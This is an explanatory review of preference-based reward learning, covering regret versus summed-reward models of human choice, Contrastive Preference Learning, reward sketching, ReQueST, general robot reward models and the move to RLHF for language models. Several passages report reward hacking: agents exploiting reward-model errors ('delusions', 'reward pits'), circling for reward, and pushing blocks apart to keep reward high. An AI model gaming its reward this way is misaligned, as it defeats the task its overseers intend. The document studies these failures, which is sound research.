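Knox and colleagues also proved that if people choose by regret, a learner with unlimited comparisons can always recover a reward with the same best policies as the true reward. This is because only clips made up entirely of best decisions have zero regret. These clips rank highest, and together they contain the best actions for every situation. The result holds even if people make mistakes, as long as they choose the clip with less regret more than half the time.

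If people choose by summed reward, recovery can fail in three cases:

- **Labellers make no mistakes.** Suppose an agent can take 0 for certain, or gamble at even odds on losing 10 or winning a prize. It should gamble for a prize of 11 but not for a prize of 9. In both cases, perfect labellers rank winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, so their answers don't show whether to gamble.
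- **Episodes vary in length.** Comparisons leave the zero point of the reward open, and here that can reverse the task. If the −1 per step in the grid becomes +1, the agent does best by never reaching the goal.
- **Clips are one step long.** The discount factor then has no effect on the answers, so the learner can't infer it, even though it may change which policy is best.

These results show how informative each kind of labeller would be, not which kind people are. The 2017 system also avoided two of the three problems, since its episodes had a fixed length and its clips lasted many steps. The remaining problem is harder to avoid because nobody can count on people to make mistakes at the right rate.

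### Fifty people and a delivery van

To find out how people choose, Knox and colleagues recruited participants on Mechanical Turk and taught them to steer a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned \$50 in the game and hitting a sheep cost \$50, and either ended the run. Each move cost \$1 on ordinary road and \$2 on brick. A coin added \$1 and a roadblock took \$1 away. The participants therefore knew the true reward before comparing any clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

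Regret predicted the answers better than summed reward, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62. A coin toss would score 0.69. The regret model gave a typical answer about a 57 percent chance and summed reward gave it about 54 percent, so neither model predicts people well. A more direct test used only pairs with the same difference in summed reward. People still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, which summed reward can't explain.

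The researchers then learned rewards from these answers and worked out the best policy for each learned reward. With about 180 or more comparisons, both models always produced near-optimal driving, although the regret model nearly always scored slightly higher. With between 18 and 90 comparisons, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often. The researchers had also collected extra comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without them.

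This is good evidence about a van on a small grid, but it may not apply to the 2017 experiments. Participants were asked to maximise the van's financial outcome, which encourages them to think about where the van will end up. The 2017 contractors were told to judge only what happened in the clip.

Regret is also much harder to use. Calculating it requires the best possible total from every situation, under a reward that changes with each training step. Knox and colleagues prepared a set of policies in advance and recorded how many coins, roadblocks and other features each would meet. They could then quickly estimate the best total for any candidate reward by checking which of these policies earned the most. This works for a reward with six weights, but it isn't clear how to choose the policies or the features for an Atari game.

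The model also assumes that labellers recognise the best decisions. Two later proposals ask less of them. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, add to the summed reward whatever the person expects to follow:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T).$$

Here $V$ can be wrong. A labeller who mistakenly believes that the speeding car can still brake might prefer that clip without wanting a crash, and keeping $r$ separate from $V$ allows for this. Assmus and colleagues assume only that labellers can tell how the policy they are watching will continue. They place their model between summed reward and regret.

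### Why the usual method may work anyway

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why the 2017 method succeeded if people don't choose by summed reward. The regret model is the 2017 formula with each action's optimal advantage in place of its reward. Under this model, the same program trained on the same answers learns the optimal advantage of each action, which the usual method then uses as the agent's reward.

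Mistaking advantages for rewards would do no harm if the learned advantages were exact. The best action in every situation has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so an agent's total can never exceed 0, and it reaches 0 only by always taking the best action. The best policies therefore stay the same. Learning also gets easier. In the grid, the true reward is −1 for a step in any direction, and the agent finds out which way to go only by reaching the goal. With advantages as rewards, it gets 0 for each step towards the goal and −2 for each step away. Knox and colleagues tested this on 100 small tasks, and a standard learning algorithm learned faster from the learned advantages than from the true reward.

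This may also explain why human labels worked better than simulated ones on Ant and Enduro in the 2017 experiments. If people judged decisions, their labels would have given the agent more immediate guidance. It can't explain another odd result, that robots trained on 1,400 simulated labels beat those trained on the true reward, because the simulated labeller did choose by summed reward.

Problems arise when the learned advantages contain errors. The comparisons don't fix the zero point, so the best action in a situation may come out at 0.3 or −0.3 instead of 0. If the agent can walk in a circle where the learned values add up to more than zero, it can get more reward by circling forever than by finishing the task. If every circle adds up to less than zero, the agent will try to end the episode, even in a task where it should keep going.

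Knox and colleagues compared two agents that used the same learned values. One treated them as rewards, and the other took the action with the highest value. The agents performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs in small grids. In 73 of those, whether the best loop had a positive or negative total value predicted which agent would do better. Extending the training clips past the end of an episode with zero-reward steps moved the best action's value closer to 0 but did not fully correct it. The researchers warn that the usual method still often gives agents an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of an episode.

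The "reward pits" in the 2018 Atari study look similar, although Knox and colleagues did not study them and the 2018 reward model had other weaknesses.

### Learning the policy directly

If the advantage of every action is known, an agent can take the best action without reinforcement learning. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) also removed the need to learn the advantages.

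Their derivation starts from an agent that gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied, like the entropy bonus in the 2017 robot experiments. If the bonus has weight $\alpha$, and the values behind $A^*$ include it, the best policy takes action $a$ with probability

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

An action's advantage is therefore just a multiple of the logarithm of its probability. Hejna and colleagues substituted this into the regret model. If $\pi$ is the policy in training, and $\sigma^+$ and $\sigma^-$ are the preferred and rejected clips, the loss for one comparison is

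$$-\ln \frac{e^{L^+}}{e^{L^+} + e^{L^-}}, \qquad L^{\pm} = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \alpha \ln \pi(a_t^{\pm} \mid s_t^{\pm}).$$

The policy is the only network in this formula. Suppose each clip has two steps, $\alpha = 1$ and there is no discounting. The policy gives the actions in the preferred clip probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in the rejected clip 0.2 and 0.5. The products are 0.20 and 0.10, so the predicted odds are two to one in favour of the preferred clip, and the loss is 0.41. Training lowers it by making the preferred actions more likely relative to the rejected ones. (Direct Preference Optimization, a method for language models, is the special case of one-step clips with the same start.)

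This also fixes the zero point of the advantages, because adding a constant to every advantage would multiply every probability by the same factor, and the probabilities would no longer add up to 1. With a limited number of comparisons, the policy can still achieve a low loss while favouring actions that appear in none of the clips. Hejna and colleagues discourage this by multiplying $L^-$ by a number between 0 and 1, which lowers the loss for policies that keep to the recorded actions.

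Contrastive Preference Learning tests its method on six tasks with a simulated robot arm, using recorded clips of 64 steps. The main baseline learned a reward from the same comparisons and then trained a policy on it. With 10,000 comparisons and numerical observations, the new method did better on five of the six tasks. With image observations, the two did about equally well, but the new method took 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million.

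The method did even better with labels for every possible pair from a smaller set of clips. For 2,500 clips, that is about 3.1 million comparisons, far more than people could provide. A program produced all of these labels by choosing according to regret, as the method assumes people do. The rival method should also have benefited from such labels, for the reasons given in the 2023 paper, so the test is less one-sided than it seems. But it doesn't show how well the method works when people choose in some other way.

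Tests on real human comparisons gave mixed results. Hejna and colleagues used four sets of recordings from the *Preference Transformer* study, with 100 comparisons for each "expert" set and 500 for each "replay" set.

| Recordings | Learned reward, then reinforcement learning | Preference Transformer | Contrastive Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
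| Hopper, expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

The new method was far ahead on one set and far behind on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the labels in the second set don't follow regret, because a single person had answered by rules planned in advance. They may be right, but then these data are a poor test of how people naturally choose. With so few answers, the researchers also had to train a second network to label many more pairs. So the method did need a learned model of people's preferences in this test, although that model compared whole clips and didn't score single steps.

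The PAWS experiments suggest another weakness: like other models fitted to whole clips, Contrastive Preference Learning may score single actions unreliably.

Later work has extended the approach. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, combine comparisons with a label on each clip that marks it as safe or unsafe. Their algorithm, PRESA, replaces $\ln \pi(a \mid s)$ with

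$$\ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, and uses the safety labels as a constraint on training. It learns neither a reward nor a measure of danger. In tests with simulated and human feedback, it learned safe policies with high rewards, and it did better than methods that had access to the true reward and the true cost of unsafe behaviour.

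### Changing the people instead of the formula

If the formula doesn't match how people choose, one could also change how people answer. Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and co-workers tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised 2026). They taught everyone the same rewards for the delivery van and changed only how people used those rewards to compare clips.

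In one experiment, people saw the summed reward or the regret of each clip on screen. Displaying these values requires knowing the true reward, so the experiment only shows what is possible. In another, people learned to work out one of the two quantities, practised with feedback and then labelled clips without help. A third experiment changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" Other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage summed reward, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage regret.

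The table shows how often each model, used without any allowance for mistakes, predicted people's answers.

| What changed | Target model | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities on screen | Summed reward | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Summed reward | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Summed reward | 60.0% | 86.3% |
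| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question | Summed reward | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

In all four experiments that tested both models, regret predicted the control group's answers better than summed reward did. This supports the 2022 finding, though most of the evidence comes from tasks that use the same van and the same kind of grid.

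Showing people the quantities had a large effect, and so did training them. Rewording the question moved people towards summed reward by about ten percentage points, which is a lot for such an easy change. In the game with chance, where tunnels sent the van to random places, no rewording clearly moved people towards its target. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to encourage people to judge by change in expected return, but the statistically significant shift was towards regret.

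Training in regret did not transfer to a new game with different rewards, in which people steered a spaceship. Participants trained in regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained in summed reward and were less confident that they could work out the quantity, but they agreed with the rule more, rating their agreement 6.6 out of 7 against 4.8. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the lack of transfer to fatigue, and also point out that the control group already followed regret fairly closely. People may judge by regret naturally and still do no better when they have to calculate it.

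Answers that fit a model better usually led to better learned rewards. In one exception, people trained in summed reward followed it much more closely in the van game, but the rewards learned from their answers were poor. Too few clips showed a run that ended early, so the comparisons did not determine the reward's zero point. The results improved after the researchers added 50 simulated comparisons with such clips. The problem that Knox and colleagues had proved for episodes of varying length therefore does arise in practice, even with cooperative labellers.

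The groups in the training and rewording experiments had only nine or ten people each. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 participants from the van training experiment and 33 of 60 from the rewording experiment for failing checks of whether they understood the task and were paying attention. The effects might therefore be smaller with ordinary labellers.

### The case for keeping summed reward

Defenders of summed reward can accept most of this evidence and still keep the formula because it is simple, works with large neural networks, and underlies years of research. People can be trained to follow it, and the training carried over to a new game. Defenders can also argue from the 2023 paper that the usual method can find good policies whether people choose by summed reward or by regret, although Knox and colleagues did not intend this as a defense of the formula.

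A reward can also be reused when the environment changes. If a road closes, the van's reward for reaching the destination is still \$50, but the best move at each junction may be different. Advantages and policies learned before the closure could therefore send the van the wrong way. If people had chosen by regret, the learned function would be an advantage function rather than a reward, and it could be out of date too.

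Summed reward therefore seems a reasonable choice when episodes have a fixed length, the instructions tell people to judge only the clip, and the agent keeps getting new feedback, all of which were true in the 2017 work. It is riskier when learning from a fixed set of answers to an open question such as "Which do you prefer?", especially if the agent can decide when to stop.

Both models assume that each clip has a single score, but some preferences don't fit any scores. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, give the example of a person who judges a robot by position, speed and stability and prefers whichever option is better on two of the three. Suppose three gaits rank as follows:

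| Gait | Position | Speed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| C | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

If a person prefers A to C, C to B, and B to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. Majority votes can also be circular, even when every voter is consistent.

Colaço Carr and colleagues dropped the reward and looked for a policy that no other policy beats on average. If each of the three gaits wins by the same margin, that policy uses each a third of the time. They proved that under standard conditions such a policy always exists, that it can depend on the current situation alone, and that a computer can find it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. A version with neural networks worked on 13 larger tasks. Their approach may matter most where many people label the same task, because a reward fitted to pooled answers has to rank the options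 in a single order even if the majority's preferences don't form one.

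## Three-dimensional worlds and physical robots

A robot in a kitchen has to learn in real time and can break things, whereas the Atari agents of 2017 and 2018 could fail millions of times without damaging anything. Two attempts at a long task may also have little in common, while any two Atari clips showed the same game. From 2018 on, researchers at DeepMind tried to address these problems, mostly by changing what they asked people to do. For several systems they no longer asked for comparisons, although for some of these they converted people's answers into comparisons afterwards.

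### Reward modelling as a general plan

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, turned the approach into a research programme. They proposed to learn a reward from the user's feedback, train an agent on it, and extend the method until it works for any task a person might want done. Their main claim was that this might be enough to make agents behave as their users intend. Besides comparisons, the feedback could include demonstrations, scores and examples of the goal.

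They argued that a suitable reward function always exists if the task can be done acceptably, because a function could reward only acceptable behaviour. The open question is whether a neural network can learn such a function from a practical amount of feedback.

The plan assumes that a model can learn what the user wants accurately enough, and that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. The second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it. Leike and colleagues replied that it holds if the user also asks for an explanation, but this helps only if people can tell a correct explanation from a convincing but wrong one.

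They expected five main difficulties:

- **Amount of feedback.** People may not be able to provide enough. (They estimated that it would cost about \$50 million to annotate every film over 40 minutes long on the Internet Movie Database.)
- **Feedback distribution.** A reward model is reliable only in situations similar to those it has learned from, but the agent also needs accurate rewards for places it has never visited.
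- **Reward hacking.** The agent may exploit errors in the reward model or interfere with the process that computes the reward. Leike and colleagues thought the first of these was possibly the greatest weakness of the whole approach.
- **Unacceptable outcomes.** Some mistakes, such as injuring a bystander, are too costly to make even once.
- **The reward-result gap.** An agent may fail to learn the right behaviour even from a correct reward, for example because it explores too little.

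The suggested remedies included collecting feedback throughout training, planning with a learned model of the environment, and asking people about events that have not happened yet.

For tasks whose results people can't judge unaided, DeepMind researchers proposed recursive reward modelling. The user trains an agent on a simpler task, and that agent then helps the user judge another agent's work on a harder one. A user training an agent to write a fantasy novel, for example, would otherwise have to read every draft. Assistants trained the same way could summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop.

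Leike and colleagues compared this to logic. In ordinary reward modelling, the agent looks for a behaviour $x$ that passes the user's check $\varphi$, which is like solving $\exists x.\,\varphi(x)$. With one assistant, the problem becomes

$$\exists x\, \forall y.\; \varphi(x, y),$$

where the behaviour has to hold up against every response $y$ from the assistant. Each further assistant adds another quantifier, so in theory the user could supervise much harder problems. In practice, an assistant's mistakes might lead to larger mistakes in the next agent, and Leike and colleagues left open whether training could prevent this. The user also has to cover every aspect of the task. If nobody checks the novel's ending, the agent can write any ending it likes.

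The paper contained no new experiments, and it warned that success was not guaranteed. It also set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow. DeepMind's later work with robots and 3D worlds tested parts of the plan, mainly those about unacceptable outcomes and the amount of feedback.

### Drawing progress over a video

A physical robot can't play sixteen games in parallel at high speed, so its experience is too valuable to discard. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, kept everything their robot arm had ever done, including failures, other tasks and random movements. This came to more than 400 hours of video. For each new task, they followed these steps:

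1. An operator steers the arm through the task several times.
2. People label a small part of the stored video.
3. A reward model learns from these labels and scores every recording in the store.
4. A policy trains on the scored recordings, without moving the robot.
5. The robot tries out the policy, and the new recordings go into the store.

The labels were reward sketches. The annotator moved through a video with the cursor and drew a curve showing how close the robot was to completing the task, from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning success. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way, while the 2017 labellers gave about 15 answers a minute. The difference in information is smaller than the difference in speed, because neighbouring frames have nearly the same value.

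Annotators largely agreed on which moments of an episode were better, but they often used different scales. Cabi and colleagues therefore didn't train the reward model to reproduce the curve. They used it to rank pairs of frames from the same episode. If the sketch $s$ puts frame $x_q$ more than 0.2 above frame $x_t$, the loss for the predicted rewards $r$ is

$$\max\{0,\; r(x_t) - r(x_q) + 0.1\}.$$

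Suppose an annotator draws 0.3 when the gripper approaches a block and 0.7 when it holds the block. If the model predicts 0.45 and 0.50, the loss is 0.05, and it falls to zero once the predictions are at least 0.1 apart. Akrour's group used the same kind of margin for rankings in 2011. A 20-second episode has 200 frames, which form 19,900 possible pairs, and a single sketch provides a ranking for every pair whose drawn values differ by enough.

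A second part of the loss, with ten times the weight of the first, penalizes scores below 0.9 for frames that the annotator marked as successful and scores above 0.7 for all others. These thresholds give the reward a fixed scale, which comparisons alone would not determine.

The table shows how often the final policies succeeded on the real arm, by the kind of objects in the basket.

| Task | Episodes with sketches | Familiar objects | More varied objects | New objects |
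|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a green object | 894 | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Stack green on red | 1,201 | 60% | 40% | 40% |

Each test used only ten starting positions, so a difference of ten percentage points could come from a single attempt. A third policy, trained with 585 sketched episodes, lifted a cloth in 74 percent of 50 attempts.

The old recordings were essential. When Cabi and colleagues kept the reward model but trained the lifting policy only on lifting episodes, the policy never succeeded. Removing just the random movements from the training data cut its success with new objects from 50 to 20 percent. Failed and irrelevant attempts are therefore worth storing if a reward model can score them.

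In another experiment, which used no stored data, the arm learned to insert a USB key into a computer while a person kept adding sketches. It started from 100 sketched demonstrations and needed about 65 more sketches. Within eight hours, its success rate averaged more than 80 percent across three runs.

Early policies often exploited "delusions", the team's term for undesired behaviour that the reward model scored highly. Annotators then sketched some of those episodes, and the team retrained both the reward model and the policy. Two or three rounds were usually enough.

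Sketching works only if people can see progress towards a goal. Cabi and colleagues said it would be hard to use for tasks where speed matters or movements repeat, as in walking. It would therefore suit few of the 2017 robot tasks, because a robot that is already running is not getting closer to a final state.

### Asking about behaviour that never happened

An agent that learns only from its own experience has to fall off a cliff before anyone can label the fall. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoided this with a method called ReQueST. It first learns a simulator of the environment from recordings. It then invents behaviour in this simulator and asks the user about it. To invent a trajectory $\tau$, it looks for the highest value of

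$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau).$$

Here $p(\tau)$ is how likely the trajectory is according to the learned simulator, and $J(\tau)$ measures how useful a question about it would be. ReQueST uses four versions of $J$, which favour

- behaviour on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees,
- behaviour with a high predicted reward, to expose reward hacking,
- behaviour with a low predicted reward, to find dangers, and
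- behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled.

A large $\lambda$ keeps the invented behaviour realistic, while a small one allows behaviour that can be strange but informative. In a car racing game, ReQueST worked best when it invented only behaviour that was possible according to the simulator. In a simple navigation task, it needed feedback on places that the agent couldn't easily reach.

The feedback consisted of simulated labels that marked single steps as good, unsafe or neutral. In the navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents that requested labels only for their real experience failed 75 percent of the time. However, Reddy and colleagues had designed the task to produce a large difference by starting the agent far from the trap in training and close to it in the test.

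In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tested ReQueST with real people in a more complex world. (Rahtz had earlier reproduced the 2017 system.) The agent sees a 3D arena in first person and has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version, the agent can fall off the edge of the arena.

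Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each, trying to stay safe. These 160 person-hours gave about 10 million frames for training the simulator. One contractor then drew reward sketches for 500 imagined clips of random behaviour. A second round covered 200 clips that the system had designed to get the highest or lowest predicted reward. Rahtz and colleagues put the sketching at 10 person-hours in total. (They also say that each sketch took about 90 seconds, which would make it 17.5 hours.)

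People gave feedback in this experiment by sketching curves, and the reward model learned to predict the height of the curve directly. Cabi and colleagues also collected sketches, but they converted them into rankings, which are closer to pairwise comparisons. This experiment's results therefore support learning a reward from human feedback in general, but they don't show how well pairwise comparisons would work in such a world.

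The contractors sketched a higher reward the closer the agent was to an apple, and a negative one near danger. An agent trained only on the reward learned from these sketches would do best to stand next to an apple forever. The researchers therefore added a hand-coded bonus for eating apples. The agent gets +100 when the predicted reward reaches at least 0.7 and then drops to 0.1 or below within 15 steps, which usually means that it has eaten the apple in front of it.

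The agent plans its actions instead of using a trained policy. It simulates 128 random sequences of 100 actions, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out the first 50 actions and plans again.

In the version with the cliff, this training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, depending on the size of the arena. All of these falls were mistakes by the contractors while exploring. An agent trained on the true reward fell more than 900 times even in the best case, but it learned to eat all three apples, while the ReQueST agent ate two on average and an agent acting at random ate one. When the researchers removed every recording with a fall and collected new sketches, the ReQueST agent was about as safe as before, so it didn't need to see real accidents to avoid them.

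In another version, an ordinary agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks. That agent learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward permanently high, and it mostly ignored the apples. Only the ReQueST agents could do the task, because their reward didn't come from the blocks and people had marked touching the blocks as bad in their reward sketches.

Replacing the sketches with labels for good, unsafe and neutral moments made the agent much worse, and it barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had few examples of success. A sketch also shows whether the agent is getting closer to an apple.

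The method needs people who can explore safely and recognise danger. It also works best when danger comes with some warning. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor is safe until it lets go, so people have little to mark as nearly unsafe. Rahtz and colleagues left testing on a physical robot to future work.

### Comparing moments of one episode

Sketches describe progress towards one fixed goal. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) needed feedback on conversations in which the goal kept changing. During five-minute episodes in a simulated 3D house, a person could ask the agent to put a tissue roll in the bath or name the colour of an object, then move on to something else.

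Comparing two whole episodes is difficult because the rooms, requests and conversations all differ. The team could have started both episodes the same way, but long interactions soon diverge, and a physical robot's surroundings are hard to reset exactly.

The team asked people to watch one episode at a time and mark where the agent made progress or a mistake. A positive mark counts as a preference for the situation after it over the one before, and a negative mark counts as the reverse. They called this the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model because it compares points in time.

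Let $U(x_{\leq t})$ be the utility that the model assigns to everything seen and said up to time $t$. For a positive mark between an earlier time $t$ and a later time $t'$, the loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\big(U(x_{\leq t'}) - U(x_{\leq t})\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This is the 2017 loss with utilities in place of summed rewards. For a negative mark, the two utilities swap places. Training skips pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them. (The published formula has no minus sign and has the utilities the other way round. Minimising it would push them in the right direction but without any limit, so the standard form given here is probably what the team used.)

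The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

Over an episode these rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial one. The starting level cancels out, which matters because nobody compared one episode with another. This also gives some protection against the "reward pits" of 2018. If picking up the tissue roll raises the utility by 0.8 and dropping it lowers the utility by 0.8, the agent gains nothing by repeating the two. The protection isn't complete, because the model's output can depend on everything earlier in the episode, so the tenth pick-up could change the utility by a different amount from the first.

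People made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. The 2017 team had used 5,500 comparisons for an Atari game. The marks covered a far wider range of behaviour, but few organisations could afford to collect that many.

The agent first learned by imitating people, and it kept imitating them while it trained on the learned reward. For this training, the system replayed a person's recorded instructions and let the agent act freely. The instructions couldn't change in response to what the agent did, so the agent had little chance to practise real conversation.

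In live tests, people judged 89 percent of the agent's attempts successful, significantly more than for an agent trained by imitation alone. Abramson and colleagues report this as both 92 and 93 percent of the human success rate, which implies that humans succeeded about 96 percent of the time. On a separate scripted test of placing one object next to another, training with the learned reward roughly doubled the success rate of imitation alone. Agents trained on programmed rewards for six such tests did well on them but badly on people's own requests. This is good evidence for learning the reward when instructions are open-ended.

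The team also tested whether repeated rounds of feedback would help the agent follow requests to build a tower. They collected 55,000 episodes from the imitating agent, trained a new agent, and collected 66,000 more from that one. The agent improved each time, and after the second round it did better than people on this task.

The gains were larger for movement than for answering questions. All marks count equally, and people tend to mark what they can judge immediately. The agent may therefore avoid a step that people usually mark as a mistake, even when that step is the only way to reach the goal.

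*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) derives preferences over time from corrections instead of marks. Its data come from 120 people who watched a physical robot arm move objects and could step in when it went wrong. The 876 corrected trajectories provide preferences about the robot's behaviour before and after the person intervened. This could save labour, because people correct robots anyway.

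### One reward model for many robots

All the systems above needed new human labels for each task or environment. Researchers now also train general reward models, which take a video of a robot and an instruction and estimate how well the robot carried it out.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained such models to give scores from 1 to 5, without comparisons. Most robot recordings show successes, so they created failures from these recordings by cutting videos short, or by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For example, a robot that puts a pepper in a pot has failed if the instruction was to clean the pot. This gave about 45,000 scored examples for training.

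They then used the larger of their two models to improve a physical arm's policy on two tasks that were not in the reward model's training data. The table shows success rates over 20 attempts.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

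The general model gave a useful reward without labels for the new task, but a person's judgement of success or failure still worked better. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google model from 2025, so its results are weak evidence of what the newest models could do.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, brought comparisons back. It's hard to say how much progress a failed attempt made after the robot has dropped the object twice, but easy to say that a successful attempt was better. They collected over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot and human demonstrators, and generated comparisons in three ways without asking anyone for new labels:

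- A successful attempt beats a failed one, and more progress beats less.
- A video of the requested task beats a video of a different task.
- A normal video beats one in which part of the action runs backwards.

The model learned from these comparisons and from progress labels, which rise in a straight line from the start to the finish of a successful demonstration. To measure what the comparisons added, Liang and colleagues tested how well the model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in new scenes. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is a perfect ranking, the model scored 0.31 with progress labels alone, 0.54 when comparisons were added, and 0.64 when the comparisons included failed attempts.

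On a physical arm, training with Robometer's reward raised a policy's success rate from 20 to 85 percent in at most 45 minutes. With the smaller RoboReward model, not the one in the table above, it reached 55 percent. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20 to 70 percent, and RoboReward did not improve it. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

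These results show that comparisons are useful for training reward models, but Robometer uses them differently from the 2017 work. No person chose between the videos, and the policy trains on predicted progress rather than predicted preference. Robometer can therefore learn whether a robot finished the job, but its comparisons contain little information about how people would like it done.

Scores and comparisons can also contradict each other. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had a language model both score and compare robot videos. In about 20 percent of pairs, the video that won the comparison had the lower score. The comparisons agreed better with human experts, so the researchers changed the scores to fit the comparisons. If the winning video has a score of 2 and the other has a 3, both get the average, 2.5, rounded up to 3. A small model trained on the corrected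 labels scored 78.0 percent on their benchmark, about the same as GPT-5 mini, which had provided the original labels.

### Letting people say what they are comparing

In some recent work, people still compare robot behaviour themselves. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), they watch two complete attempts instead of the short clips used in 2017, because clips from different stages of a long task are hard to compare. They also choose what to judge, such as speed, safety or neatness, and give a separate answer for each. If one robot sets the table faster and the other handles the plates more carefully, they don't have to decide which is better overall.

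A single reward model learns from all the answers. It takes the name of the quality, $l$, as an input, so it can learn that "fast" and "speed" mean much the same. If people prefer attempt $\tau^+$ to attempt $\tau^-$ on that quality, the loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(\tau^+ \mid l) - r(\tau^- \mid l)\big),$$

which is the 2017 loss with a separate reward for each quality. The policy then learns to imitate recorded attempts while seeing how each one scored on every quality. To get good behaviour, the user asks it for high scores.

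Torne and colleagues tested this on four tasks with a physical arm (putting a cube in a chosen bowl, folding shorts, serving toast and setting a table) and two in simulation. The success rate was 38 percentage points higher than with methods that used a single overall preference or only a success signal. In one of the simulated tasks, the recordings showed a robot placing a nut on the left peg quickly or on the right peg slowly. The policy could combine the two and place it on the right peg quickly, which no recording showed.

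Giving several answers per pair takes longer than giving one, so the advantage per minute of human time is probably smaller. With this method, whoever runs the robot decides how much speed to give up for safety, and can change that decision without retraining the policy. In the 2017 method, each labeller made that trade-off implicitly in every answer.

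## From clips of behaviour to text

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. Pretraining on a very large body of text teaches it to continue documents, which is different from answering questions. In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training these models, the model may respond to a quiz question by asking for the capital of Italy, because one quiz question usually follows another in its training data.

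From 2019 on, researchers at OpenAI, including Christiano and Amodei, applied the 2017 method to language models. The procedure became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

### A reply in place of a clip

The policy is now the language model. Its observation is the text so far, and its action is the next token. Four other things changed:

| | Robots and Atari, 2017 | Language models |
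|---|---|---|
| What people compare | Clips of one to two seconds | Whole replies |
| Starting point of the two options | Usually different | The same prompt |
| Predicted reward | One for every step | One for the whole reply |
| Policy and reward model at the start | Untrained networks | Copies of a pretrained network |

Both replies answer the same prompt, so a labeller can't prefer one for its better starting position, as could happen with the 2017 clips. The dispute between summed reward and regret also matters much less here. The best possible total from the start, $V^*(s_0)$, is the same for both replies, and $V^*(s_k)$ is zero for both because nothing follows a finished reply. The reply with the higher reward therefore has lower regret by the same amount, and the two models predict the same choices. Their predictions can differ again in a long conversation, where a reply affects what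 the user asks next.

People judge whole replies and the reward model scores them whole, so the model never has to divide a total among single steps. The learning algorithm still has to assign credit to individual tokens, because the reward arrives only after the last one. The reward's zero point no longer matters in principle, since every prompt gets one reply and one reward.

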